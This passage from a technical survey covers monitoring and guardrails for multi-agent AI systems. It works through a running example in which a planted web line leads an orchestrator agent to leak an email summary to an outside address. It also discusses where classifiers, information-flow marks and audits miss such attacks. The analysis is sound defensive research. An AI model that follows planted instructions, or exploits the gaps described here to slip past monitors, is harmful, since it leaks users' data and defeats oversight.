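| Constitutional Classifiers++, with probe | 5.5% | conversations with users |
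| Gemini probe and Flash | about 8% at the lowest error | users' prompts about cybersecurity |
| SIEVE | about 57% of calls in harmless tasks | tool calls |
| Shavit's audit | 26.5% of harmless calls | recorded tool calls |

The formulas also apply to messages, and a second stage can reuse a cached prompt whatever it is checking. An operator would still have to measure q on its own traffic. Code can compare a tool call's name and arguments with a plan, but most messages between agents are prose, so a code check would probably send an even larger share of messages to the costly model.

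Auto mode's protection against persuasive explanations is also hard to transfer. The classifier can ignore an agent's prose when it judges a tool call, but m3 is all prose, so a check that ignored prose would have nothing to evaluate. Checking the researcher's tool calls instead would not help much, because the researcher only opened web pages, as the orchestrator had asked.

Returning a refusal to the sender should work better. If a check blocks m2 because of the remark about November, the orchestrator can rewrite the message without the remark, so a false alarm leads to one extra rewrite. A false alarm causes more delay when agents broadcast, because every receiver has to wait for the new version.

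Probes could check messages with very little extra computation, because they use internal values that the receiving model already computes as it reads. But the operator needs access to those values, which customers of a commercial service usually lack. The probes would also need new training, because the published ones look for requests about weapons or hacking, which don't resemble an instruction to copy an email to an archive.

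Any cheap check's misses are hard to find, because the cascade never examines unflagged messages again. Running the costly check on a random sample of unflagged messages would help only if harm were common. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, and the cheap check flags 10% of traffic and misses 7% of harmful messages, only about one unflagged message in 130,000 is harmful. An operator would learn more by putting known harmful messages into test runs and counting how many the cheap check flags.

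## Checking where authority or trust changes

A cascade checks every message at least once. The most common way to avoid this is to check a message only when it crosses a boundary. A boundary is a point where text reaches a recipient with more authority than its source, or where it is given more trust than before. Agent systems have four such boundaries.

| Boundary | Where it lies in the copper task | What changes there |
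|---|---|---|
| Outside content comes in | web pages reach the researcher | a stranger's text enters an agent's context |
| Delegation | m2, m4, m6 | one model's output becomes another's instructions |
| Return | m3, m5, m7 | whatever a subagent has read can influence the agent in charge |
| Action with outside effects | web searches, the email | a decision becomes something nobody can take back |

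The rule saves few checks in the copper task, because m2 to m7 are all delegations or returns. It saves far more when agents of equal standing talk at length. In the ten-agent debate, none of the 450 deliveries is a delegation or a return, so the operator would check only what enters the debate, what leaves it and any tool calls.

### Outside content coming in

AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* lists five kinds of input to an agent: user messages, tool outputs, messages from other agents, content retrieved from outside sources, and memory. It says retrieved content is the input developers most often leave unchecked. It advises blocking even low-confidence matches for planted instructions, because the possible damage is severe. For offensive language in a low-risk internal application, the check can return a score and leave the decision to the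 application.

AWS also suggests limiting agents to approved websites where possible. The copper researcher could probably get its prices from two or three exchanges, but it would miss much of the week's news if it were limited to a short list of sites.

Claude Code scans files, web pages, command output and the responses of external tools before the agent reads them. If something looks like a planted instruction, the scanner adds a warning that tells the agent to distrust the content and return to what the user asked for. Because the scanner doesn't block the content, the agent can still use other information on a suspicious page, such as prices. However, the warning only works if the model heeds it.

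### How a message gains authority in a delegation

The mailer receives m6 in the position normally used for a user's request. If the orchestrator copies the archive address from m3 into m6, the mailer has as much reason to use that address as if the user had approved it.

This can happen without an attacker. Suppose the orchestrator decides that the whole sales team would like the summary. Claude Code's classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so it should block the orchestrator from emailing the team directly. But if the orchestrator delegates the email, the classifier that monitors the mailer sees an explicit instruction to send it, which is why Anthropic also checks the delegation.

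Another approach is to keep permissions out of the prose altogether. Let A₀ be the set of actions the user has authorised, and let every delegation pass on only some of the permissions the sender holds:

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …

In the copper task, A₀ would include reading the web, running calculations and sending one email to the colleague. The mailer would receive only the permission to send that email, so ordinary code could reject the archive address regardless of what m6 contained. *DelegateGuard* (2026) adapts this idea from older security systems, in which a program can take an action only if it holds a token for it. It assumes that any agent that has read a tool result, a memory or a message may be working for an attacker. It also deals with cancellation. If the user calls off the copper task after m6, the mailer may still have the job in its queue, so cancelling the task must also cancel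 everything delegated from it.

Someone still has to turn m1 into a list of permissions, and plain-English requests rarely specify exactly what they allow. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) concludes that no widely deployed authorisation system fully solves delegation between autonomous agents.

### Why the check on a return only warns

A subagent with a harmless task can still come under an attacker's control when it reads a planted instruction. Claude Code's classifier therefore reviews everything the subagent did before its results go back to the agent that delegated the task. The classifier can block a delegation, but it can only attach a warning to the results.

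Anthropic does not explain the difference, but it is probably mostly due to timing. Refusing a delegation wastes little, because the subagent has not started. By the time the subagent reports back, it has done its work, and any files it changed stay changed. Discarding its report would waste that work without undoing any harm, and the orchestrator would know less about what had happened.

A review of actions would also miss a planted line that the researcher honestly quotes in m3. The scan of incoming pages is more likely to catch it. The copper system would be safer if it held a suspicious m3 until someone had looked at it, because the next steps lead to an email.

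### Checks next to the action

OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, which is the last point where the system can still stop the email. That check still needs m1, or an earlier check on the delegation, to establish who chose the recipient. For security work, OpenAI recommends comparing the target, the arguments and the caller's identity with a written scope that someone approved beforehand. The copper system could store the colleague's address in such a scope before any agent reads the web.

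Most tool calls have no serious effects, and Claude Code sorts them into three tiers to avoid checking them all.

| Tier | What it contains | Why it skips or gets the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reading and searching files, planning, and anything the user has always allowed | the built-in tools cannot change anything |
| 2 | edits to files inside the project | the user can review and reverse them through version control |
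| 3 | shell commands, web requests, external tools, new subagents, files outside the project | these can do real damage, so the classifier checks them |

The exemptions have to be narrow. Many users have set Claude Code to always allow shell commands, and if that setting stayed in force, the most dangerous actions would bypass the classifier. Auto mode suspends such broad permissions but keeps specific ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. The second tier also has a weakness, because an edit inside the project can have effects outside it. For example, if a server automatically loads a configuration file from the project, editing that file can change how the server behaves.

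The operator also has to define what counts as outside. By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts only the code repository the agent is working in, and users can add their company's services. AWS recommends setting strictness separately for each tool, with a strict content filter on web search results and a check for personal data on a customer database.

### Marks that follow the content

The checks described so far judge each crossing separately. *Information-flow control*, a technique from computer security, instead records where content came from and keeps that record attached as the content moves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to agents in FIDES, the system that MAS-Guard's developers compared with their own.

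Every piece of data has a mark, either T for trusted or U for untrusted. Anything an agent produces gets the combined mark of everything it has read, and

T ⊔ U = U

so one untrusted input is enough to make the output untrusted. A second mark lists who may read the data. If a result draws on two documents, only people who may read both documents may read the result. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the marks with the tool's policy. For a powerful tool, the policy may require that both the decision to call it and its arguments are trusted. The code does not have to recognise an attack, so clever wording cannot get past it.

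In the copper task, the software marks m1 and m2 as trusted. The researcher then opens a web page, which is untrusted, so m3 is untrusted too. The orchestrator reads m3, and from then on everything it writes is untrusted, including m4 and m6. The mailer reads m6 and tries to send the email, and the policy blocks the call.

That stops the copy to the archive, but it also stops every legitimate copper summary, because the task always involves reading the web. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted content in a *variable* and giving the orchestrator only the variable's name. A separate model without tools writes the summary and puts it in the variable. The orchestrator takes the colleague's address from m1 and tells the mailer to send the variable's contents. The policy for the email tool can then require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text. Since the orchestrator never reads the planted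 line, it cannot copy the archive address into m6.

Some tasks require a decision based on untrusted content. Suppose the user wants the email sent only if copper fell by more than 5%. The separate model can answer this with a yes or no, and the operator can allow the orchestrator to read that answer. A false web page could still cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no cannot carry an address to the orchestrator.

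### How much the marks prevented, and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted instructions. They used GPT-4o and compared FIDES with a basic agent that reads everything directly. The attack figures leave out cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored. The other columns give the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

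| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy checks stopped every attack, whichever agent they protected. But they cut the basic agent's average completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only eight points of that loss. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points. Some failures were unavoidable under the policy. Several banking tasks, for example, required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

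The researchers marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used, so the zero shows only that the mechanism works when the marks are right. An operator can't assume they will be. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework, where a tool counts as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. Labels can also be too coarse. In Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, the labels for GitHub, a site that hosts code, treat everything in a private repository as trusted, so if an employee pasted a planted line there, it would not be marked as untrusted.

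AgentDojo is also out of date. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out because current frontier models resist its planted instructions without any defence, and uses two newer benchmarks on which attacks still succeed. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated company workflows, agents without enforced policies completed about 90% of tasks, but 30 to 40% of attacks succeeded. With APPA, the agents completed 88 to 90% of tasks and no attack succeeded in 600 runs.

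APPA keeps the marks but gives a blocked agent ways to continue. The agent can start a temporary copy of itself to read the untrusted content. The copy picks up the untrusted mark, returns its answer in a form fixed in advance, such as a number or a choice from a list, and then disappears. The agent can also get approval for one exact call, which changes no marks and does not carry over to the next call. Removing the temporary copies lowered completion with one model from 88% to 56.5%, and removing the suggested ways around a block lowered it to 35%. No attacks succeeded in either case, so the security came from the policy checks, and these features helped the agent complete more tasks.

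FIDES did much worse on Bench-Corp, completing 36 to 46% of tasks while 26 to 35% of attacks succeeded. However, the researchers gave it policies that left out many of the benchmark's rules, so the comparison is weak evidence of how FIDES performs at its best. All 600 runs also came from the same 20 workflows, and an attacker who studied APPA might succeed more often.

### What the boundary rule misses

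A false fact can ruin the result without triggering any of these checks. In the ten-agent debate, one agent might misremember a price in the first round and the other nine might repeat it, without any of their messages crossing a boundary. The analyst's m5 does cross a boundary, but a check for planted instructions would still pass its mislabelled price change. Marks do not help either, because they record where a figure came from, not whether it is right. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a planted instruction could make the separate model write an empty summary, which FIDES would send to the correct person.

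Any error that reaches the colleague must pass through the email tool, so the operator can recalculate the figures there. But by then the other agents would have built on the mistake.

Private data that passes between a company's own agents is harder to catch this way, because it may never reach an outside boundary. AgentLeak found that this kind of leak was common even without an attacker. Reader lists can help if they name individual people or agents instead of the whole company. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who is not supposed to know them yet, asks about them. After the assistant has read both emails, the list of permitted readers for its reply is

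{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the software will not send the reply to Marco without asking. Nobody attacked the system, and the reply might look harmless to a check that read only its text.

FIDES treats a user's message as trusted and public by default, so the remark about November has no protection. If the firm labels all of m1 as private, m2 becomes private too, and a strict policy then blocks every web search, because a search sends words to an outsider. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser policy for tools that send data out, allowing a call if all the recipients may read the data or if the agent made the decision in a trusted context. When the researcher starts its first search, it has not yet read anything untrusted, so a search that mentions the November sale would go through. To protect the remark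 without blocking the research, the firm would have to label that sentence separately and keep it out of m2.

### When marks spread to everything

Marks combine but never disappear on their own, so they accumulate. If each message an agent reads has an independent chance u of carrying a mark, the chance that the agent is still unmarked after k messages is

(1 − u)ᵏ

With u at 5%, this is 36% after 20 messages and 8% after 50. Nearly every agent is marked by then, so a rule that checks marked content checks almost everything. Security researchers call this *label creep*.

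In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how a system's layout affects the spread. The simulation contained no language models, only tasks of up to 20 tool calls, some of which produced sensitive data. They measured the share of calls that produced sensitive data or came after the agent had received some. With five tool-using agents and four sensitive calls, routing every message through one orchestrator raised this share by about five percentage points compared with direct connections. The copper system has this layout, and its orchestrator picks up the marks of everything it passes on.

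Direct connections reduced the spread but gave the operator more routes to monitor. If every agent can write to every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190. Limiting sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. But marks spread even in the best layout, so the researchers conclude that a system also needs safe ways to remove them.

A person can remove a mark by vouching for the content. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email with a list of ten jobs, each of which needs a powerful tool. The user can either approve the email once, which lets the agent do all ten jobs, or approve each job separately. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES on AgentDojo and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals. They argue that the number of approvals is the right measure of the burden a defense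 adds, because most products already ask a person before an important action. But approving a long email once is safe only if the user reads all of it, including any line an attacker planted.

A system can also confine the marks to a subagent. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a subagent can read untrusted content, use tools within the policy and write a message, while the agent that started it remains unmarked. APPA's temporary copies work similarly, but they cannot return free text. A copy could send back this week's copper price as a number but not a paragraph of news. The number could still be false, and APPA's developers let the operator decide whether to trust it.

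Marks can also select which messages get a second check that uses more compute. They show that an agent read a web page before it wrote a report, but not whether anything harmful from the page ended up in the report. The second check can look for that. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a model that checks outgoing text also receives every private record that might have influenced that text, which helps it recognise a paraphrase or a coded reference. For the copper task, such a check could compare m2 with the remark about November instead of searching for secrets in general.

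*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) measured how much closer tracking might add. Its tool, NeuroTaint, compares the meaning of the untrusted source with the agent's final action, and tests whether the agent would have acted the same way without that source. On 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 on a scale where 1 means it found every real influence and raised no false alarms. A baseline that the researchers call FIDES scored 0.522.

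The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers designed the scenarios around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for. They also report that the baseline misses cases in which a web page changes the agent's choice of tool, although FIDES, as Costa and colleagues describe it, marks that choice as untrusted and can block the call. Memory is a more convincing weakness, because if one agent saves a note on Monday and another reads it on Thursday, the mark is lost unless the software saves it with the note. NeuroTaint does save the mark, but it examines a run only after the run has finished. It could therefore explain how the archive address got into m6 but could not stop the email.

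## How well the messages that matter can be identified

Each selective method depends on a guess about which messages matter. A boundary rule bases this guess on a message's position, and a cascade bases it on what a low-compute check finds in the message. Researchers have mostly tested such guesses on runs that have already failed, because people can then read the whole record and work out what went wrong.

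### Naming the step that caused a failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this into a task called *failure attribution*. A language model receives the record of a failed run and has to name the agent and the step that caused the failure. Because a run can contain several mistakes, the researchers look for a *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with one mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is decisive if

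Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. In the copper task, correcting either the analyst's mislabelled price change in m5 or the orchestrator's copy of it in m6 would fix the email, so the right answer is m5.

Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, and their runs have at most ten steps. The exception, Magentic-One, is a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web-browsing agent, and its runs have up to 130 steps. The next table gives the share of runs in which each method named exactly the right step. The last two rows come from *FALAT* (2026), whose method searches a record by tracing the dependencies between steps.

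| Method | Algorithm-generated systems | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, best result of three prompting methods | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |

Accuracy has improved a lot since 2025, but even the best method here picks the wrong step more often than the right one. Long records are especially hard, and all three GPT-4o methods scored close to zero on runs of 93 steps or more.

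Some apparent errors are disagreements about the right answer. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators all chose the same point of failure in 74% of cases, and at least two agreed in 96%. A later version of the dataset accepts several answers for some runs, according to *DeFA* (2026). A perfect score is therefore not a realistic target, and a method's answer is still useful if it names m6 when the label is m5.

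The agent responsible for a failure is easier to identify than the step. When GPT-4o read the whole record at once, it named the right agent in 51 to 55% of runs. Totals over many runs were more reliable, and all three GPT-4o methods correctly found that the web-browsing agent made more decisive errors than any other agent in Magentic-One. An operator can likewise total the verdicts on past failures to decide which agent to watch, even if no single verdict is reliable.

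But the operator first has to know which runs failed. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any error signal. Models that judged the same failures also disagreed about the cause.

### From hindsight to a live run

*AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the newest figures, comparing GPT-5.5 with its own statistical model of a run. One test set, BFCL, has 103 failed runs in which a single agent calls tools over several turns. The other has 54 failed runs of Magentic-One. In the columns marked "three guesses", a run counts as correct if the right step was among the method's top three.

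| Method | BFCL, one guess | BFCL, three guesses | Magentic-One, one guess | Magentic-One, three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 11.7% | 35.2% | 13.6% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.5, whole record at once | 16.5% | 58.3% | 31.5% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.5, one step at a time | 9.7% | 49.8% | 3.7% | 46.9% |
| AgentSoV | 37.5% | 62.5% | 39.3% | 54.1% |

GPT-5.5 failed to identify the decisive message in more than two thirds of cases, even with the whole transcript and after being told that something had gone wrong. A check on a live run has only the messages so far and no information about whether the run will fail, so it is unlikely to be more accurate.

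The step-by-step method, in which the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake, comes closest to a live check. Its first guess was worse than chance on both test sets, probably because the risk of a false alarm adds up with each step, so the model often stops too early.

Knowing the correct answer can also help in hindsight. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave GPT-4o the answer to the question the agents had been trying to solve, its step-by-step accuracy on the algorithm-generated systems was 25.5%, compared with a below-chance 15.3% without the answer. On Magentic-One, the answer made no clear difference. A guardrail usually doesn't have the correct answer to compare with.

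A guardrail's task is easier in other ways. It does not have to find the earliest decisive error, since stopping the archive address at m6 prevents the leak even though the trouble began in m3. It can also check several messages. The three-guess columns are the relevant ones for an operator who can check three messages, and there AgentSoV's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks to about four points on BFCL and less than three on Magentic-One. Choosing three steps at random would already include the right one in 41% of the Magentic-One failures.

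Failure attribution tests also don't measure false alarms on successful runs, because they include only failed runs. A method could score well at identifying the faulty step and still be useless as a guardrail if it found an equally suspicious step in every successful run.

Some methods that score each step can identify the decisive error only from the finished record. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) gives every step a reward and treats the step with the lowest reward as the decisive error. Software could calculate each reward as the step happens, but an operator can't tell which is lowest until the run ends. To use the rewards live, the operator would need to set a fixed threshold instead and measure its false alarms separately.

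### AgentSoV's model of a run

AgentSoV, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, borrows a method from factories and treats a run of several agents as a production line. When a car door does not fit, the cause may be a machine several stations earlier. Engineers model how deviations travel down the line to trace the cause and to decide where to put sensors.

The first step is to group messages into stages. In Magentic-One, a stage is one instruction from the orchestrator and the reply to it. The copper task would have three stages: m2 and m3, m4 and m5, and m6 and m7. Software then turns the text into short lists of numbers, so similar texts get similar numbers. For BFCL, it instead uses simple measurements, such as the number of failed tool calls.

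Two equations describe stage k:

xₖ = Fₖxₖ₋₁ + Bₖuₖ + Hₖzₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cₖxₖ + vₖ

xₖ is the state of the work after stage k, including any deviation it carries, and xₖ₋₁ is the state one stage earlier. The input uₖ is what the stage receives, such as the orchestrator's instruction. The disturbance zₖ is an error that begins at this stage. The reading yₖ is the part that a monitor can observe. The terms wₖ and vₖ are random variation in the work and the reading.

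The capital letters are tables of numbers that set how strongly one quantity affects another. Fₖ determines how much of the earlier state carries over, Bₖ the effect of the input, Hₖ how a new error enters the state, and Cₖ how much of the state appears in the reading. If an entry in Fₖ is 0.9, 90% of that kind of deviation survives the stage. An agent that checks and corrects the work it receives would have smaller entries in Fₖ.

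AgentSoV fits its model to runs without faults, then uses it to predict what each reading should be in a normal run. For a failed run, it subtracts the predictions from the actual readings and looks for the disturbance that best explains the differences. An error in the analyst agent's stage cannot explain an odd reading in the stage of the researcher agent, which finished first. AgentSoV can therefore trace a failure to an early stage with a small deviation instead of a later one with a large deviation. Setting F to zero, which removes the carry-over, lowered accuracy on BFCL from 37.5% to 27.6%.

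Once fitted, the model analyses a run in about 0.02 seconds on a laptop and needs no language model to produce a result. The fastest GPT-5.5 method took 2.7 seconds.

The same model can choose which stages to monitor. If the operator can afford to read b stages, AgentSoV picks the set S* that gives the largest value of

log det(Σ Jₗ + ηI), summed over the stages l in S, where S has at most b stages

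Jₗ is a table of how much the reading at stage l reveals about each possible source of error, compared with normal variation. Σ adds up these tables for the chosen stages. I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and η is a tiny number, 0.000001 in the experiments, that keeps the calculation stable. The determinant, det, reduces the sum to one number, which is large if the combined readings are enough to distinguish the sources and close to zero otherwise. Taking the logarithm does not change which set of stages scores highest.

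Suppose the copper system has two possible sources of error, the researcher and the analyst, and the operator can take two readings. A reading of m3 shows only the researcher's errors. Readings of m6 and m8 both show a mixture of the two. With invented numbers,

J for m3 = [1 0; 0 0], and J for m6 and for m8 = [1 1; 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Reading m6 and m8 gives a sum of [2 2; 2 2], whose determinant is zero, because the second mixture adds nothing that would separate the sources. Reading m3 and m6 gives [2 1; 1 1], with a determinant of 1, so the rule picks m3 and m6.

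### Influence is uneven and often fades

To measure how much an input matters, the researchers set it to zero in the fitted model and calculate how far a later reading moves. In Magentic-One, the effect on the final reading was below 0.1 for several middle stages but about 1.1 for stage 20. If these figures are right, an operator who spreads checks evenly over a run checks many messages that have little effect on the result.

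Earlier inputs also had less effect on the failing stage. The average effect was about 0.40 for the input one stage before the failure, and 0.25, 0.22 and 0.13 for inputs two, three and four stages before. The effect did not decline steadily on BFCL, where inputs two stages back had slightly more effect (0.21) than those one stage back (0.18).

The model may account for part of the fading. In a stable linear model, an effect shrinks as the software multiplies it by F at each stage. But copied text can arrive complete after any number of stages, as when the orchestrator copies the archive address from m3 into m6. The Magentic-One version of the model also gives the orchestrator's opening plan a separate route to every later stage, so the fading figures do not include the plan's influence. A bad plan could affect the last stage as much as the first.

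Failures often began at stages that were not the most influential. In Magentic-One, the inputs to those stages had an average effect of about 0.5 on the final reading, and many scored below 0.3. An operator who checked only the most influential messages would miss many of the stages where failures begin.

Influence in this sense also differs from harm. For Magentic-One, it measures how far the numbers that represent a text would move. Adding a second email address to m6 would probably move them very little, because nearly all the text stays the same, but that change leaks the summary. The method seems better suited to errors that alter the substance of the work, such as the researcher reporting on the wrong metal.

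### When a tenth of the stages is enough

On Magentic-One, reading 10% of the stages was enough to identify the faulty step as accurately as reading all of them. On BFCL, this took reading a much larger share of the stages.

The Magentic-One result is encouraging for selective checking, but it is weak evidence. Full observation found the right step in only 39.3% of the 54 failures, or about 21 runs, which is roughly four more than GPT-5.5 got right. Observing a tenth of the stages therefore matched a low score. The comparison also does not show that the chosen stages worked better than a random tenth would have.

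Reading more messages can even reduce accuracy. The researchers hid the outputs of one agent at a time and measured the change in accuracy. In Magentic-One, hiding the web-browsing agent reduced accuracy the most. This fits the Who&When finding that the same agent made the largest number of decisive errors, and it is a reason to put a check on m3. In AEGIS, a set of runs with five agents and deliberately inserted faults, hiding two of the agents improved accuracy because their outputs obscured the signs of the fault.

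In AEGIS runs, which can have several faulty agents, AgentSoV identified the exact set of faulty agents 46.8% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the best GPT-5.5 method. The gap was much smaller when the task was to identify only one faulty agent, with AgentSoV at 89.7% and GPT-5.5 at 86.8%. AgentSoV's statistical model helps most when faults from several agents overlap.

The selection rule is designed for diagnosis, so it may choose a stage that comes too late to prevent anything. Still, the operator can use earlier runs to choose the stages before a new run starts. Deciding when to use a check during a run is a harder problem, and it is one of scheduling. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose stages using a linear model, but agents that change course completely after one sentence may not behave linearly.

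### Which failures a message check can reach

Another way to guess which messages matter is to ask what usually goes wrong. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy that sorts failures into 14 types and three categories. They developed it by reading 150 records closely, then used a language model to apply it to 1,642 records from seven frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches each category to a place where a check could go.

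| Category | Share of failures | Place for a check | Example in the copper task |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | each agent's task and role description | the mailer's role does not limit who may receive summaries |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | handoffs from one agent to another | the orchestrator ignores a note that the figures are monthly |
| Task verification | 23.5% | the criteria for accepting finished work | no agent compares the summary with the price table |

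Only about a third of the failures concern how agents work together, and checks on messages would not catch all of those. The most common type in this category, at 13.2%, is an agent whose actions do not match its reasoning, which another agent's messages may never reveal. Ignoring another agent's input accounts for 1.9% and withholding information for less than 1%. Fixing failures in the largest category, system design, requires better instructions before the run starts.

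These shares are a poor guide to security, because the taxonomy covers ordinary failures and not attacks such as a line planted in m3. They also show how often each type of failure occurs, not how often it causes a run to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared successful and failed runs and found that faulty verification strongly predicted failure. An operator who can run only a few checks could therefore reasonably put one on the agent that approves the work.

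MAST comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that work for different people and keep private information. Some failures occurred in both settings, such as delegating a task and then not using the answer. Distorting the scope of a task was more serious when the agents served different people. Other failures, such as not discovering what another party's agent can do, are not in MAST. A copper firm that hires a vendor's researcher should therefore check m2 and m3 for changes in scope as well as for planted text.

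### How the layout spreads errors

The layout of a system also affects which messages are worth checking. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four ways of arranging several agents. It tested 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark, with equal computing budgets.

| Layout | Tasks completed | Error amplification |
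|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, results joined at the end | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| All agents write to each other | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator with workers | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator, and workers also write to each other | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The last column gives the researchers' estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text in the run records. It does not measure wrong results, so it does not show that independent agents multiply errors seventeenfold or that an orchestrator prevents most of this. Independent agents never exchange messages, so 17.2 cannot be the rate at which errors pass from one agent to the next.

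The difference is much smaller when measured by the share of failed tasks. Independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent (63.0/53.4), and the ratio for the other three layouts was roughly 1.0. The paper's own figure for this ratio is about 1.1 to 1.3. Error amplification also had no significant effect on performance once the researchers controlled for the other measurements. The study therefore only weakly supports the claim that a central orchestrator stops errors from spreading.

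Its breakdown by type of error is more useful for placing checks. Single agents left out facts established earlier at a rate of 15.8 to 25.2%, compared with 8.3% when an orchestrator combined the workers' results. Calculation errors fell less, from at least 20.9% to 18.3%, which suggests that an orchestrator is a poor substitute for recalculating the analyst's figures in m5. Misunderstandings between agents were rare (1.8%) when workers wrote only to the orchestrator but rose to 12.4% when they also wrote to each other, so messages between workers may deserve more checks there.

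*From Spark to Fire* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about orchestrators. It models errors like an infection. If s(t) lists how likely each agent is to hold the error after round t, then in the early rounds

s(t + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA)s(t)

A records which agents receive messages from which, β is how readily an error passes along a link, and δ is how readily an agent drops it. I is again the table with ones on its diagonal. The error grows if

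βρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of A, increases as the agents have more links. If every link counts as 1, ρ(A) is about 1.7 for the copper system's orchestrator and three workers. It would be 3 if all four agents wrote to each other.

For the same β and δ, errors should therefore take hold more easily without an orchestrator. In the runs, they spread quickly through systems with a central hub and more slowly where agents wrote to each other directly. The fitted β was also higher with a hub. In one version of the model, it was 0.67 with a hub and 0.37 without one.

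The two studies may disagree because an orchestrator can either catch errors or spread them. The orchestrators in Kim and colleagues' study cross-checked the workers' results before combining them. But an orchestrator that accepts a false statement and repeats it passes the error to every worker at once. In the copper system, that makes m3 and m5 better places for a check than any single delegation that follows them.

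Systems without a hub have their own weak points. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one case, agents worked in a chain, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, ten agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. These are single cases, but they suggest different checks. The chain needs a check at each handoff on whether the evidence supports the claim. In the debate, it may be more useful to find the round where a dissenting agent changes its answer and read the messages it received just before.

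## Spending a fixed number of checks

Before its agents start work, an operator may already know how many checks it can run. It might have a monthly budget for model calls, for example, or enough reviewers to read fifty runs a day. It can calculate where those checks would help most, as AgentSoV does when it picks the stages that best reveal the source of an error, or it can choose messages at random. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on the same tasks.

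### How BRA-Audit chooses its audit points

BRA-Audit treats a run as a graph. Each point is an output, such as a message, a tool result or an intermediate answer, and an arrow leads from each output to any later output that uses it. At some of these points, called *audit points*, a separate language model reads the output and the earlier outputs that led to it, following each branch back to the previous audit point.

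The agents work in rounds. Before each round, a scheduler uses the graph of the run so far to place the audit points. The operator sets an audit ratio, such as 0.4, and the scheduler may audit that share of the candidate outputs, rounded down to a whole number.

The scheduler first gives every output u a weight:

w(u) = gap(u) × reach(u)

The gap is the number of rounds since an output from u's agent was last chosen as an audit point. The reach is the number of outputs that u can affect, including u itself. An output therefore has a large weight if nobody has audited its agent for a long time or if much of the later work depends on it.

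The *exposure* of an output is its own weight plus the weights of everything before it, back to the last audit point on each branch. If S is the set of audit points, the total is

J(S) = Σ exposure(v), summed over all outputs v

The scheduler calculates how much each possible audit point would reduce J, picks the one with the largest reduction, recalculates, and continues until it has used up its checks.

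Suppose four outputs form a chain in which each uses the one before, and all four agents have a gap of 1. The weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Without audits, the exposures are 4, 7, 9 and 10, for a total of 30. Auditing an output removes its contribution, and those of all earlier outputs, from the exposure of each later output.

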